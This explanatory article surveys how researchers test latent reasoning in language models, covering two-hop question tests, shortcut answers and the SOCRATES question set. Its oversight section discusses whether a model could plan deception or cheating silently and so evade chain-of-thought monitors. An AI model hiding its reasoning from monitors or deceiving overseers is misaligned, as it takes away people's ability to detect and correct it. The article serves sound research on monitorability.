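# Measuring latent reasoning in language models: how tests produce false successes and false failures

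## What latent reasoning is and how it is tested

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many questions require the model to combine several facts or steps before it can answer. Often it writes out the steps before the answer, and researchers call these written steps a chain of thought (CoT). In latent reasoning, the model instead combines the facts inside the network and writes only the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, calls written reasoning explicit and latent reasoning implicit.

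An experimenter measuring latent reasoning sees only the question and the model's answer, and has to infer from the answer whether the model reasoned. To keep that inference manageable, most studies use questions that need two facts to answer, which is about the smallest task that counts as latent reasoning.

### A question with two hops

The standard example is the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025). To answer it, a person recalls that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon connects the song to Ono but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

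Researchers call Imagine the head entity (e1), John Lennon the bridge entity (e2) and Yoko Ono the answer entity (e3). The fact that leads from e1 to e2 is the first hop, and the fact that leads from e2 to e3 is the second hop. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats each relation as a function. If r1 stands for "performer of" and r2 for "spouse of", then r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the two-hop question asks for r2(r1(e1)). Each function needs a single value, so the paper uses only relations with one correct answer or one that is much better known than the others. The Imagine question is of the second kind, because Lennon married twice and Ono is by far the better-known spouse.

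A model allowed to use CoT can write that the performer is John Lennon, then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. In the no-CoT condition, it must write "Yoko Ono" straight away.

### What happens inside the network

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first phase when they are trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Experimenters use it to teach a model facts that could not have been in its pretraining data.

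Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers, also called blocks. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. For every token in the text, each layer takes in a list of numbers, updates it and passes it on. The updated list is that token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and a model that must answer immediately has only one forward pass to work out the first token of its answer.

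Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Balesni and colleagues point out that, if so, a model can chain two facts in one forward pass only if the first is stored in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose the link from Imagine to Lennon is stored around layer 10 and the link from Lennon to Ono around layer 20. The forward pass retrieves Lennon at layer 10 and carries that information upward in the hidden state, so layer 20 can use it to retrieve Ono. If the positions were swapped, the pass would not retrieve Lennon until layer 20, and it could not return to layer 10 for Ono because each layer runs only once.

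Writing removes this constraint. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, and every layer can use it on the next pass. Written reasoning can also continue for as many steps as the model has room to write, whereas the number of layers limits how many steps it can take silently. Pan and colleagues cite both proofs and experiments for this limit. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops in real models follow the order of the layers, as this account assumes.

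### The basic test

The usual procedure puts four questions to the model.

| Question | Instruction | Correct answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performed Imagine? | Answer the question | John Lennon | Knowledge of the first hop |
| Who is John Lennon's spouse? | Answer the question | Yoko Ono | Knowledge of the second hop |
| Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine? | Reason step by step | Yoko Ono, after naming Lennon | Ability to combine the facts in writing |
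| Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine? | Answer directly, with no other text | Yoko Ono | Latent reasoning |

The first three questions are needed to interpret the result of the fourth. A model that does not know who performed Imagine will fail the two-hop question for that reason, so its failure is not evidence about its reasoning. If it knows both facts but cannot combine them even with CoT, the problem may be the wording of the question. The fourth result is informative when the model passes the first three. Even then, latent reasoning is only one possible explanation for a pass, and its absence is only one possible explanation for a failure.

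Accuracy is a blunt measure because a near miss and a wild guess both count as wrong. Where experimenters can see the model's probabilities, they also report the loss, which for a one-token answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Test loss is the loss on questions that the experimenters kept out of training. To estimate the loss expected by chance, Balesni and colleagues shuffle the answers among the test questions and compute the loss on the mismatched pairs. If the loss on the true answers is no lower, the model favours the correct answer no more than an answer to another question.

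### Early results

Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the field's first widely used measure, the compositionality gap. They asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed questions whose component facts they could state. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both single facts. If a model knows both facts behind each of 100 questions and answers 60 of the questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Latent composability, a more recent measure, counts successes instead and excludes guessable and unusable questions.

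The gap persists in models newer than GPT-3. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks, including naming the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park lies. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 39% in the one with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another open family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Size therefore helps, but with diminishing returns: the paper found no improvement between Llama 3's 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned version of its 405-billion model. The gap also varies widely by task. Across a wider set of tasks, it ranged from 20% to 100% for the 3-billion Llama 3 model, so a single figure is a poor measure of a model's ability to combine facts.

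A gap of 39% also means that the model got the other 61% right, but the measure doesn't show how. Yang and colleagues investigated this by examining hidden states instead of counting correct answers. They built a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 types of fact combination and tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, an earlier family of Meta models, on it. Their prompts are incomplete sentences, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", but the method is easy to apply to the "Imagine" example.

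The test for the first hop would change "the performer of Thriller" to "the performer of Imagine" and check whether the hidden state at the end of that phrase now points more strongly to John Lennon. The measure of this is the probability of the first token of Lennon's name when the hidden state is treated as if it were the final one. The test for the second hop would adjust the hidden state to point even more strongly to Lennon and check whether the model's predictions for the whole question move closer to its predictions when asked directly about Lennon's spouse.

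The first effect appeared about 70% of the time and the second about 60%, where chance would give 50% for each. Both appeared in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. These averages are modest, but results varied widely between fact types. For up to 23% of fact types, there was evidence of both hops in more than 80% of cases. The first hop also grew clearly stronger in larger models, while the second stayed roughly flat.

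Yang and colleagues suggested that the second hop's lack of improvement with model size might point to a fundamental limit in the architecture or in pretraining. That was a reasonable question in early 2024, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for such a limit. They also pointed out that their method follows one narrow route through the network and could miss reasoning spread across other layers and tokens, so the true figures may be higher. The study does support the conclusion that some latent two-hop reasoning exists and that it depends heavily on the kind of fact involved.

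### Why the answer matters for oversight

Developers increasingly deploy models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A common precaution is to have a second model review the agent's actions and often its chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves that intention out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

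How much a monitor can rely on a model's chain of thought depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for that reason. If a model cannot link the song "Imagine" to Yoko Ono without writing down John Lennon, it presumably cannot plan an elaborate deception without writing down much more, and a monitor that reads everything it writes has a good chance of catching it. If the model can do hard reasoning silently, a harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the model is not planning harm. They acknowledge that generalizing from trivia to deception is a big step, because a model working out how to exploit a flaw in its own training may have most of the relevant facts in its context and would not need to recall them from memory.

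*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that written reasoning might not stay informative and described several ways in which training could make it less so. For instance, when developers reward final answers for looking good, that training can also change the reasoning text. By late 2026, AISI had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could, according to the Chinese technology site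 凤凰网科技. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that the model completes half the time without CoT at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, with a wide margin of error. The same forecasters had expected slower progress, predicting from data up to April 2026 that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

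Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, this ability comes with general capability and will be hard to train away. The Russian business magazine Инк, covering OpenAI's research on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, also mentions architecture, training methods and the wish to save on computation as factors. A smaller model with a long chain of thought (CoT) can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor but costs more to run. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the two-hop study who now works at OpenAI, wrote that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

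### Two ways to misread a result

Much depends on the fourth question in the test, but both right and wrong answers to it can be misleading.

A spurious success is a correct answer that the model reaches without the reasoning that the test is meant to detect. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning goes from her birth year, 1984, to Los Angeles and then to the United States. But Johansson is American, and a lot of text mentions her and the United States together, so a model can produce the right country from her name alone. The Imagine question has the same weakness, since many pages about the song also mention Yoko Ono.

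A model that does well on a few hundred questions of this sort without a chain of thought may still need to write its steps down on an unfamiliar task, where no training text has already paired the starting point with the answer. A monitor would then see those steps. A safety team that relied on the test results might wrongly conclude that the model reasons well without writing anything down, and that reading its chain of thought is hardly worth doing.

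A spurious failure is a wrong answer that the test setup causes in a model that has the ability being tested. A study by Balesni, Korbak and Evans provides an example. They first published it as *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), and claimed in the subtitle that models which learn that A leads to B and B leads to C fail to learn that A leads to C. They based this claim on models fine-tuned on pairs of invented facts, which could recite each fact but, without CoT, combined them no better than chance. In a later version, they reported that models can combine an invented fact with a real one, and they dropped both the general claim and the title.

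Anyone who took the first title at face value could reasonably conclude that a model must write down even two steps of reasoning, and so that a chain of thought showing nothing wrong means the model is planning nothing wrong. Overrating written reasoning in this way is probably a worse mistake than underrating it. A team that underrates it loses a useful tool but will look for other safeguards, which a team that overrates it may see no reason to do.

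## How a model can answer correctly without combining facts

A spurious success on the "Imagine" question can occur because the model memorised the whole answer from a document or because it learned an association that leads to Yoko Ono from only part of the question. The usual categories for these routes come from research on single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied how models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". They tested for three behaviours that could produce the right word: repeating a sentence from the training text, choosing the place that appears most often with "Barack Obama", and choosing the place that appears most often with "was born in". All three have counterparts in two-hop questions, where names can provide a further clue.

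### Memorising the whole answer

Suppose a quiz site prints the question "Who was married to the singer of Imagine?" with the answer underneath. A model trained on this page can store the link between the song and the spouse as a single fact. Instead of computing r2(r1(e1)), it can then look up r3(e1) in one step, where r3 is a third relation meaning "spouse of the performer of". *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which continent will host the next Olympic Games. When the next host was Japan, a model could have learned "Asia" directly from text about the Games and answered without retrieving the country.

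Balesni and colleagues think memorised answers could explain much, but not all, of models' success without chain of thought on questions about real people and places. The size of the effect is difficult to establish because, as they note, it is hard to filter documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus. A search for the question's exact wording would miss a page that gives the same information in different words.

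### Guessing from the subject

A model can answer the Scarlett Johansson question through a subject-object shortcut, linking the head entity (Johansson) directly to the answer entity (the United States) because the two often appear together, regardless of what the question asks about them.

Ju and colleagues found many questions whose subject and answer often appear together in text. One asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and they counted 35,435 co-occurrences of Twitter and the United States in English Wikipedia. Another asks where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters. The model is supposed to identify the Coca-Cola Company first, but Fanta and Atlanta also appear together often enough that it can skip this step.

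The shortcut is easiest to see when it produces a wrong answer. Elazar and colleagues gave models sentences in which the word that usually appears with the subject was unlikely to be correct. Given "Paris is not the capital of ___", a model answered "France". If the sentence had left out "not", a test would have counted the same habit as knowledge of a capital city.

### Guessing from the relation

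A relation-object shortcut ignores the subject. The phrase "the country of" often precedes "the United States" in English text, so a model that has learned only this association will get the Johansson question right, and every other question with the same answer. If the answer to 30 of 100 questions is the United States, a model can score 30% by giving that answer every time.

In an example from Elazar and colleagues, a model correctly completed "Daria debuted on ___" with MTV, but MTV was also the channel that appeared most often with "debuted on" in the model's training text. The correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model knew anything about *Daria*.

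A check that looks only for links between subject and answer can miss this shortcut. Ju and colleagues list a question about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country of citizenship. The expected answer was Donald Trump, and they did not find the two men mentioned together in Wikipedia or in a sample of another corpus. They infer that a model would have to work out Rivers's nationality first. But a model that associates "head of state" with Trump could answer correctly without knowing who Rivers is.

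### Guessing from a name

Sometimes the question contains the answer. For the question "In which state is the city that is home to the University of Washington?", the bridge entity is Seattle and the answer is Washington, which a model can copy from the university's name. Scoring is also harder when the answer's name contains the bridge entity's name.

A name can hint at the answer without containing it. Elazar and colleagues discuss Enrico Fermi, whose name sounds Italian, so a model might correctly guess that he was born in Rome. They point out that one would want a good model to make an educated guess if the fact was missing from its training data. But in a test of latent reasoning, a correct guess counts as a false success.

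### Whether the model used the shortcut

The paper that introduced the Johansson example also examined how far an established test allows shortcuts. It searched Dolma v1.5, a large public corpus of pretraining text, for the subjects and answers in Compositional Celebrities, the question set that Press and colleagues published with their work on the compositionality gap. The subject and answer appeared together at least once for 85.3% of the questions, and for every question in three of the 17 categories. Ju and colleagues found something similar in a set of 3,000 questions with two to four hops, where more than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together in Wikipedia.

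These figures show that a shortcut was possible in most cases, but not that a model used one. A model may learn nothing usable from a single joint appearance in a huge corpus. Related things also tend to appear together, as "Imagine" and Yoko Ono do because Lennon connects them. Famous subjects have more text written about them, so a model is likely to know each single fact better and to combine the facts more reliably. A model that always reasoned through the bridge could therefore do best on the questions with the most co-occurrence.

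A count of zero is not conclusive either, because Dolma is only a stand-in for the training data of most commercial models, which their developers do not disclose. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, add that filtering the test questions does not rule out that the two single facts appeared together during pretraining, in which case the model may have memorised them jointly. Filtering still matters, since Pan and colleagues report that performance drops nearly threefold without the direct shortcuts that the SOCRATES dataset was designed to exclude.

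To show that a shortcut caused an answer, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The ideal experiment would retrain the model on text with different co-occurrences, but this is usually too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing data. For each subject, they compared the two words that appeared with it most often, kept the rest of the sentence the same, and measured how much more often the model's prediction matched the more frequent word. They did the same for phrases, and also compared sentences that occurred in the training text with paraphrases that did not.

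In BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, being the word that appeared most often with the subject in the training text raised a word's chance of being chosen by about 19 percentage points. Being the word that appeared most often with the phrase raised it by 12 points, and having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by 3. The last figure probably understates memorisation, because a sentence that differed by one comma counted as new. The estimates also assume that the researchers accounted for everything that influences both the training text and the predictions. BERT is an old model and the sentences tested single facts, so the numbers do not carry over to two-hop questions in current models. They do show that a model's answers can depend on which words appear together in its training text.

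Ju and colleagues tested multi-hop questions by editing facts inside the model. Suppose an edit changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, and the model now names France as the host country. If it still gives Asia as the host continent, it has presumably not used the country to find the continent. The study applied three editing methods to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) and asked each question in three wordings. Depending on the model and method, the models gave the old answer to at least one wording in 15% to 24% of cases, even though they answered all the single-hop questions correctly after the edit. The questions that got the old answer in all three wordings tended to have more co-occurrence.

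An old answer is good evidence of a shortcut but not proof. An edit may change how the model answers the direct question without changing every place where the network stores the fact, and a model that combined facts from an unedited copy would also answer "Asia". In a further test on questions with more than ten co-occurrences, the researchers switched off the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers. The share of old answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in Llama 2, but by less than 4 in GPT-J. This mixed result is not surprising, since a model can use a shortcut and combine facts at the same time.

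Some questions leave much less doubt about whether a model combined facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and there is little reason for a text about Tesla to mention radon. In the paper's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly without CoT. It would be hard to explain those scores by co-occurrence alone.

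### Shortcuts in arithmetic

Pan and colleagues distinguish factual shortcuts, such as the link between Johansson and the United States, from structural ones, which exploit regularities in the form of a problem. An experimenter can rule out factual shortcuts by generating new sums, since no document will contain the answers to most of them, but this does not rule out structural shortcuts.

For *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction. A typical problem is to find c, given a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a and c = b + 5. The model had to answer immediately. The arithmetic was modulo 23, which kept the numbers small by making results wrap round from 22 to 0, like hours on a clock. Training problems had one to five steps. The researchers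 removed test problems that shared their opening calculations with training problems, so the model could not recall an intermediate result from training.

When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved 100% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, which were longer than any it had trained on. The researchers then used patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different problem to see whether the answer changes. This indicated that the model worked out each step as the step ended and passed the result on to the next. When the researchers kept each token from using anything outside its own step, the model lost this ability altogether. This is strong evidence of latent reasoning, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

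When the researchers shuffled the order of the steps in the training problems, accuracy on five-step problems fell to around 40% and depended heavily on how many steps subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. The table gives the shuffled-order results.

| Length of problem | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
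| 5 steps | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, so the model did about as well as guessing on the hardest problems. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortcut in which the model adds and subtracts the numbers in the order they appear, without working out the variables. Take a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. The shortcut computes 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is the correct value of c. If the middle step is b = 3 − a instead, the correct answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23. The shortcut then fails because subtracting a changes the sign of every number in it.

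A test set with few subtracted variables would have made this model look like a capable reasoner. The model trained on ordered problems lost little accuracy on steps that subtract a variable, so the shortcut explains GPT-2's results better than the difficulty of those steps does.

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They chose problems whose intermediate results lay between 0 and 22, so the models did not need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the steps. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The number of steps, which the test appears to measure, mattered less than whether the model could add and subtract the given numbers directly.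 The researchers could examine only the answers of these larger models, so the evidence that they used a shortcut is weaker than for GPT-2.

Models have since improved at calculating without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but that frontier models of the time still could not solve five-digit ones. Higher scores do not show which method a model used, so a test of step-by-step calculation still needs problems on which the likely shortcuts fail.

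### Shortcuts in reading

In reading tests, the model is given the facts and need not recall them, but it may still be able to answer without combining them. Researchers recognised this before the current generation of language models. HotpotQA is a set of human-written questions intended to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which in the standard form come with eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain reserve was created to protect. The reader should learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

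Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from two paragraphs. It scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, when the best systems scored about 70. They also examined 100 questions of the bonobo type by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. Graduate students scored 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing, compared with 87 for a group that had all ten paragraphs. Replacing the irrelevant paragraphs with more confusing ones cut the model's score to 47, but retraining it on the new kind of paragraph raised the score to 60, which shows that a model can learn another shortcut after a test removes one.

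*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used HotpotQA to test COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought), a newer form of latent reasoning. COCONUT trains a model to replace its written steps with "latent tokens". Instead of producing a word, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, which gives it extra passes through the network without producing readable text. The paper tested whether the model uses those passes to reason.

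The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with COCONUT and planted a shortcut in the training data by putting a long passage before each question. GPT-4o wrote these passages, which were related to the correct answer but did not state it. The trained model scored close to 100% on questions with a passage that favoured the correct answer, 13% on the original questions, and nearly 0% on questions with a passage that favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored a little over 60% on all three sets. Testing the first model only on questions with helpful passages would have given a nearly perfect score, even though it could hardly do the task.

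Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on the planted passages to latent tokens. After the first round of training, which used ordinary written reasoning, about 20% of the errors on the misleading questions followed the planted passage. From the second round, which introduced latent tokens, the share was close to 100%. But by then the model had also received twice as much training on the planted passages. The experiment had no comparison model that kept writing its steps for just as long, so it cannot separate the two causes.

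A second experiment tested more directly what the latent tokens do. While models answered MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers swapped in reasoning from other questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 63% to 43% when the reasoning was written, but stayed at 61% when it was in latent tokens, so the tokens' content made almost no difference to the score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tokens are mostly placeholders and that the rest of the network computes the answer. However, many MMLU questions test recall, and a model may have little use for intermediate steps on them. The tokens might matter more on tasks that require such steps.

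## Removing shortcuts from questions about real facts

An experimenter who knows which shortcuts a model might take can leave out the questions that allow them. The most elaborate attempt to do this for facts about the real world is SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a set of 7,232 two-hop questions. It comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the source of the Scarlett Johansson example. Sohee Yang led both this study and the 2024 study of hidden states in LLaMA-2.

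Real facts are worth the extra work because the model learned them during pretraining, along with everything else it knows. But the experimenter cannot control what the model read about them.

### Finding facts that seldom appear together

The facts used to build SOCRATES came from Wikidata, a free database that stores each fact in three parts, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). Many of these facts can be chained into two-hop questions, but most of the chains are of little use here because their two ends often appear together in text, as "Imagine" and Yoko Ono do.

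Yang's team therefore chose kinds of facts where the subject of the question and its answer are seldom otherwise related. A birth year makes a good bridge, since a person has no connection with most of what happened that year. For example, a question could ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Johansson was born. The answer is the Czech poet Jaroslav Seifert, and an article about an American film star is unlikely to mention him.

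The researchers wrote a template for each combination of relations. Each template is a sentence that has a gap for the head entity and stops where the answer should begin. One template can produce a question for every suitable person in the database.

The researchers then searched 4.8 billion documents, which served as a proxy for the models' training data, and discarded any candidate question whose head and answer entities appeared together in even one document. This rule removes the Olympics question about Johansson. It could also remove the one about Seifert, because an encyclopedia page on 1984 might list both Johansson's birth and Seifert's prize.

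Such a strict rule is bound to discard some harmless questions. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a version of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled mentions of people, places and things, so they could count how often any two appeared together. Their models correctly answered about 7% of a set of single-fact questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Allowing a few joint appearances would keep more questions, but the right number would differ from model to model.

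Yang's team later added a web search, which can find pages missing from the 4.8 billion documents. This check is useful but incomplete, because a search engine does not return every page that mentions two names, and the pages online today differ from those a developer collected a year or two earlier.

### Asking with part of the question missing

The document search targets links between the head entity and the answer, so it doesn't detect when a model guesses from the wording, as when "the country of" suggests the United States. To catch such guesses, SOCRATES adapts a filter from an earlier study.

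In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) also give the model two incomplete versions of each question, called ablated prompts. For the "Imagine" question, the first leaves out the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and the second leaves out the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If the model completes either one with "Yoko Ono", it did not need the whole question, and the researchers drop that question for that model. The first prompt detects a model that names a generally popular answer, and the second detects one that links the song directly to Ono.

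Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. The filter removed 10% of them for Pythia 12B, an open research model, and 14% for Llama 3 70B, with four other models in between. Because the filter depends on a model's own answers, each model is tested on a slightly different set of questions.

The filter can err in both directions. A model that memorised the full question and its answer from a quiz site may fail both ablated prompts, because neither matches what it memorised. The question then stays in the test, and the memorised answer counts as a success. The filter can also discard a case of latent reasoning. "The spouse of Imagine" makes sense only if it means the spouse of the song's performer, so a model that answers "Yoko Ono" may have silently supplied the missing relation and recalled Lennon.

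Researchers still use this filter, sometimes without a document search. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) asked two-hop questions in five languages. For each language, they kept a question only if the model knew both single facts in that language and failed the ablated prompts in all five. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 3,538 of the 10,059 remaining English questions, or 35%. One of their questions asks for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. A page about Laver could easily mention Canberra, so some of the 35% may come from memory, and the ablated prompts cannot show how much.

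Another check replaces the head entity instead of deleting it, so the question still makes sense. If the question about "Imagine" becomes one about "Thriller" and the model still answers "Yoko Ono", its answer does not depend on the song. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that a model kept its original answer on 7.9% of questions after such a swap. Leaving those questions out lowered the model's accuracy only from 75% to 74%. These results are good evidence that the model used the head entity, but a model that had memorised the answer for each song would also pass this check.

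SOCRATES has one more safeguard, against questions in which part of a name gives away the answer, as with the University of Washington.

### The scores of 41 models

Yang's team tested 41 models, the strongest of them from 2024. Without CoT, latent composability was 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With CoT, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, so unclear questions or missing facts cannot explain much of its failure without CoT.

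The best models scored above 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. Such a gap would not appear if the models could chain any two facts they knew, or if they could never chain facts silently.

Scores on unfiltered questions were about three times as high. Taken at face value, this means that shortcuts account for around two-thirds of the apparent success in an ordinary test.

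The SOCRATES scores for 2024 models are now out of date. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, includes many questions with a year as the bridge, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of its two-hop questions correctly, close to the SOCRATES scores and far below Gemini 3 Pro's 60%. Open models have also improved. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report that they score 37% to 64% on two-hop questions from memory.

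The January 2026 set relies on the design of its questions, not a search of documents, to guard against shortcuts. Besides combining unrelated facts, its author chose kinds of question with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The two sets are not directly comparable. When a question spells out "1900 plus" a number, the model can infer that it needs a year, and the set has fewer kinds of question than its size suggests. The Gemini score is also somewhat uncertain, because the author could not switch off that model's written reasoning and had to discard replies that contained any. He puts the chance that undetected reasoning substantially inflated the result at a little under 10%. Even so, we can't infer from a low score on year questions in 2024 what models can do at the end of 2026.

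### A test made almost entirely of years

The overall SOCRATES score looks like an average over many kinds of question. The paper's own count of questions by bridge entity shows otherwise.

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of the set | Best models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | About 6% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | Above 80% |
| Other | 91 | 1.3% | – |
| Total | 7,232 | 100% | About 8% |

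With these shares, the overall score is nearly the score for years. Suppose a model gets 6% of the year questions and 80% of the country questions right. The years contribute 0.964 × 6, or 5.8 points, to its overall score, and the countries contribute 0.023 × 80, or 1.8 points. The sum is 7.6%, the same as GPT-4o's result. The match is partly luck, since the inputs are rounded and each model is scored only on the facts it knows. If the set were split equally between year and country questions, the same model would score 43%.

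Both figures would correctly describe the same model, and they differ only because the mix of questions differs. Someone who reads only "7.6%" will conclude that GPT-4o could hardly reason latently, while someone who reads "43%" will conclude that it often could.

The mix of question types is largely a result of the filtering method. Two things that belong to the same country tend to appear in the same documents, so a rule against shared documents removes most questions with a country as the bridge. Two things that only share a year rarely appear together, so questions about them usually remain. The filter therefore removes many of the questions that models do well on, and this can lower the overall score even though the filter was meant to prevent spurious successes. Yang's team did not intend this effect, and the paper reports scores by type as well as overall.

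The same effect could account for some of the threefold difference between filtered and unfiltered questions. Three times 7.6% is about 23%. A model with fixed scores of 6% on years and 80% on countries would reach 23% without any shortcut if the share of questions with a country as the bridge rose to about 23% and the rest had a year. To measure how much shortcuts contribute, an experimenter would have to compare questions of the same kind, such as country questions whose two ends share a document and country questions whose ends do not.

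The filter is also biased towards little-known head entities, because a person mentioned in 50 documents has far fewer chances to share one with the answer than a person mentioned in five million. The check on single facts only partly guards against this. A model may be able to state an obscure person's birth year when asked directly, but still not retrieve it early or strongly enough to use it in a second step.

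The country score is also based on only 166 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. The margin is wider for models that know only some of the facts. The score is precise enough to distinguish results for countries from results for years, but not to rank the best models.

### A model with open training data

The 4.8 billion documents are only a proxy for GPT-4o's training data. Researchers can search the actual training data of OLMo 7B, because the Allen Institute for AI published it along with checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Yang's team used both to study whether and when a model can learn to answer a two-hop question if no training document mentions both the question's starting entity and its answer.

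OLMo answered 13 of the 110 eligible questions correctly at some point in training. For 12 of those 13, it had learned both single facts before it first got the two-hop question right.

Latent reasoning would produce this order, since a model cannot combine facts it has not yet learned. A model that learned the answer as a separate association would not need to learn the single facts first. If the order were random, the two-hop answer would come last of the three in about a third of cases, or roughly four of the 13.

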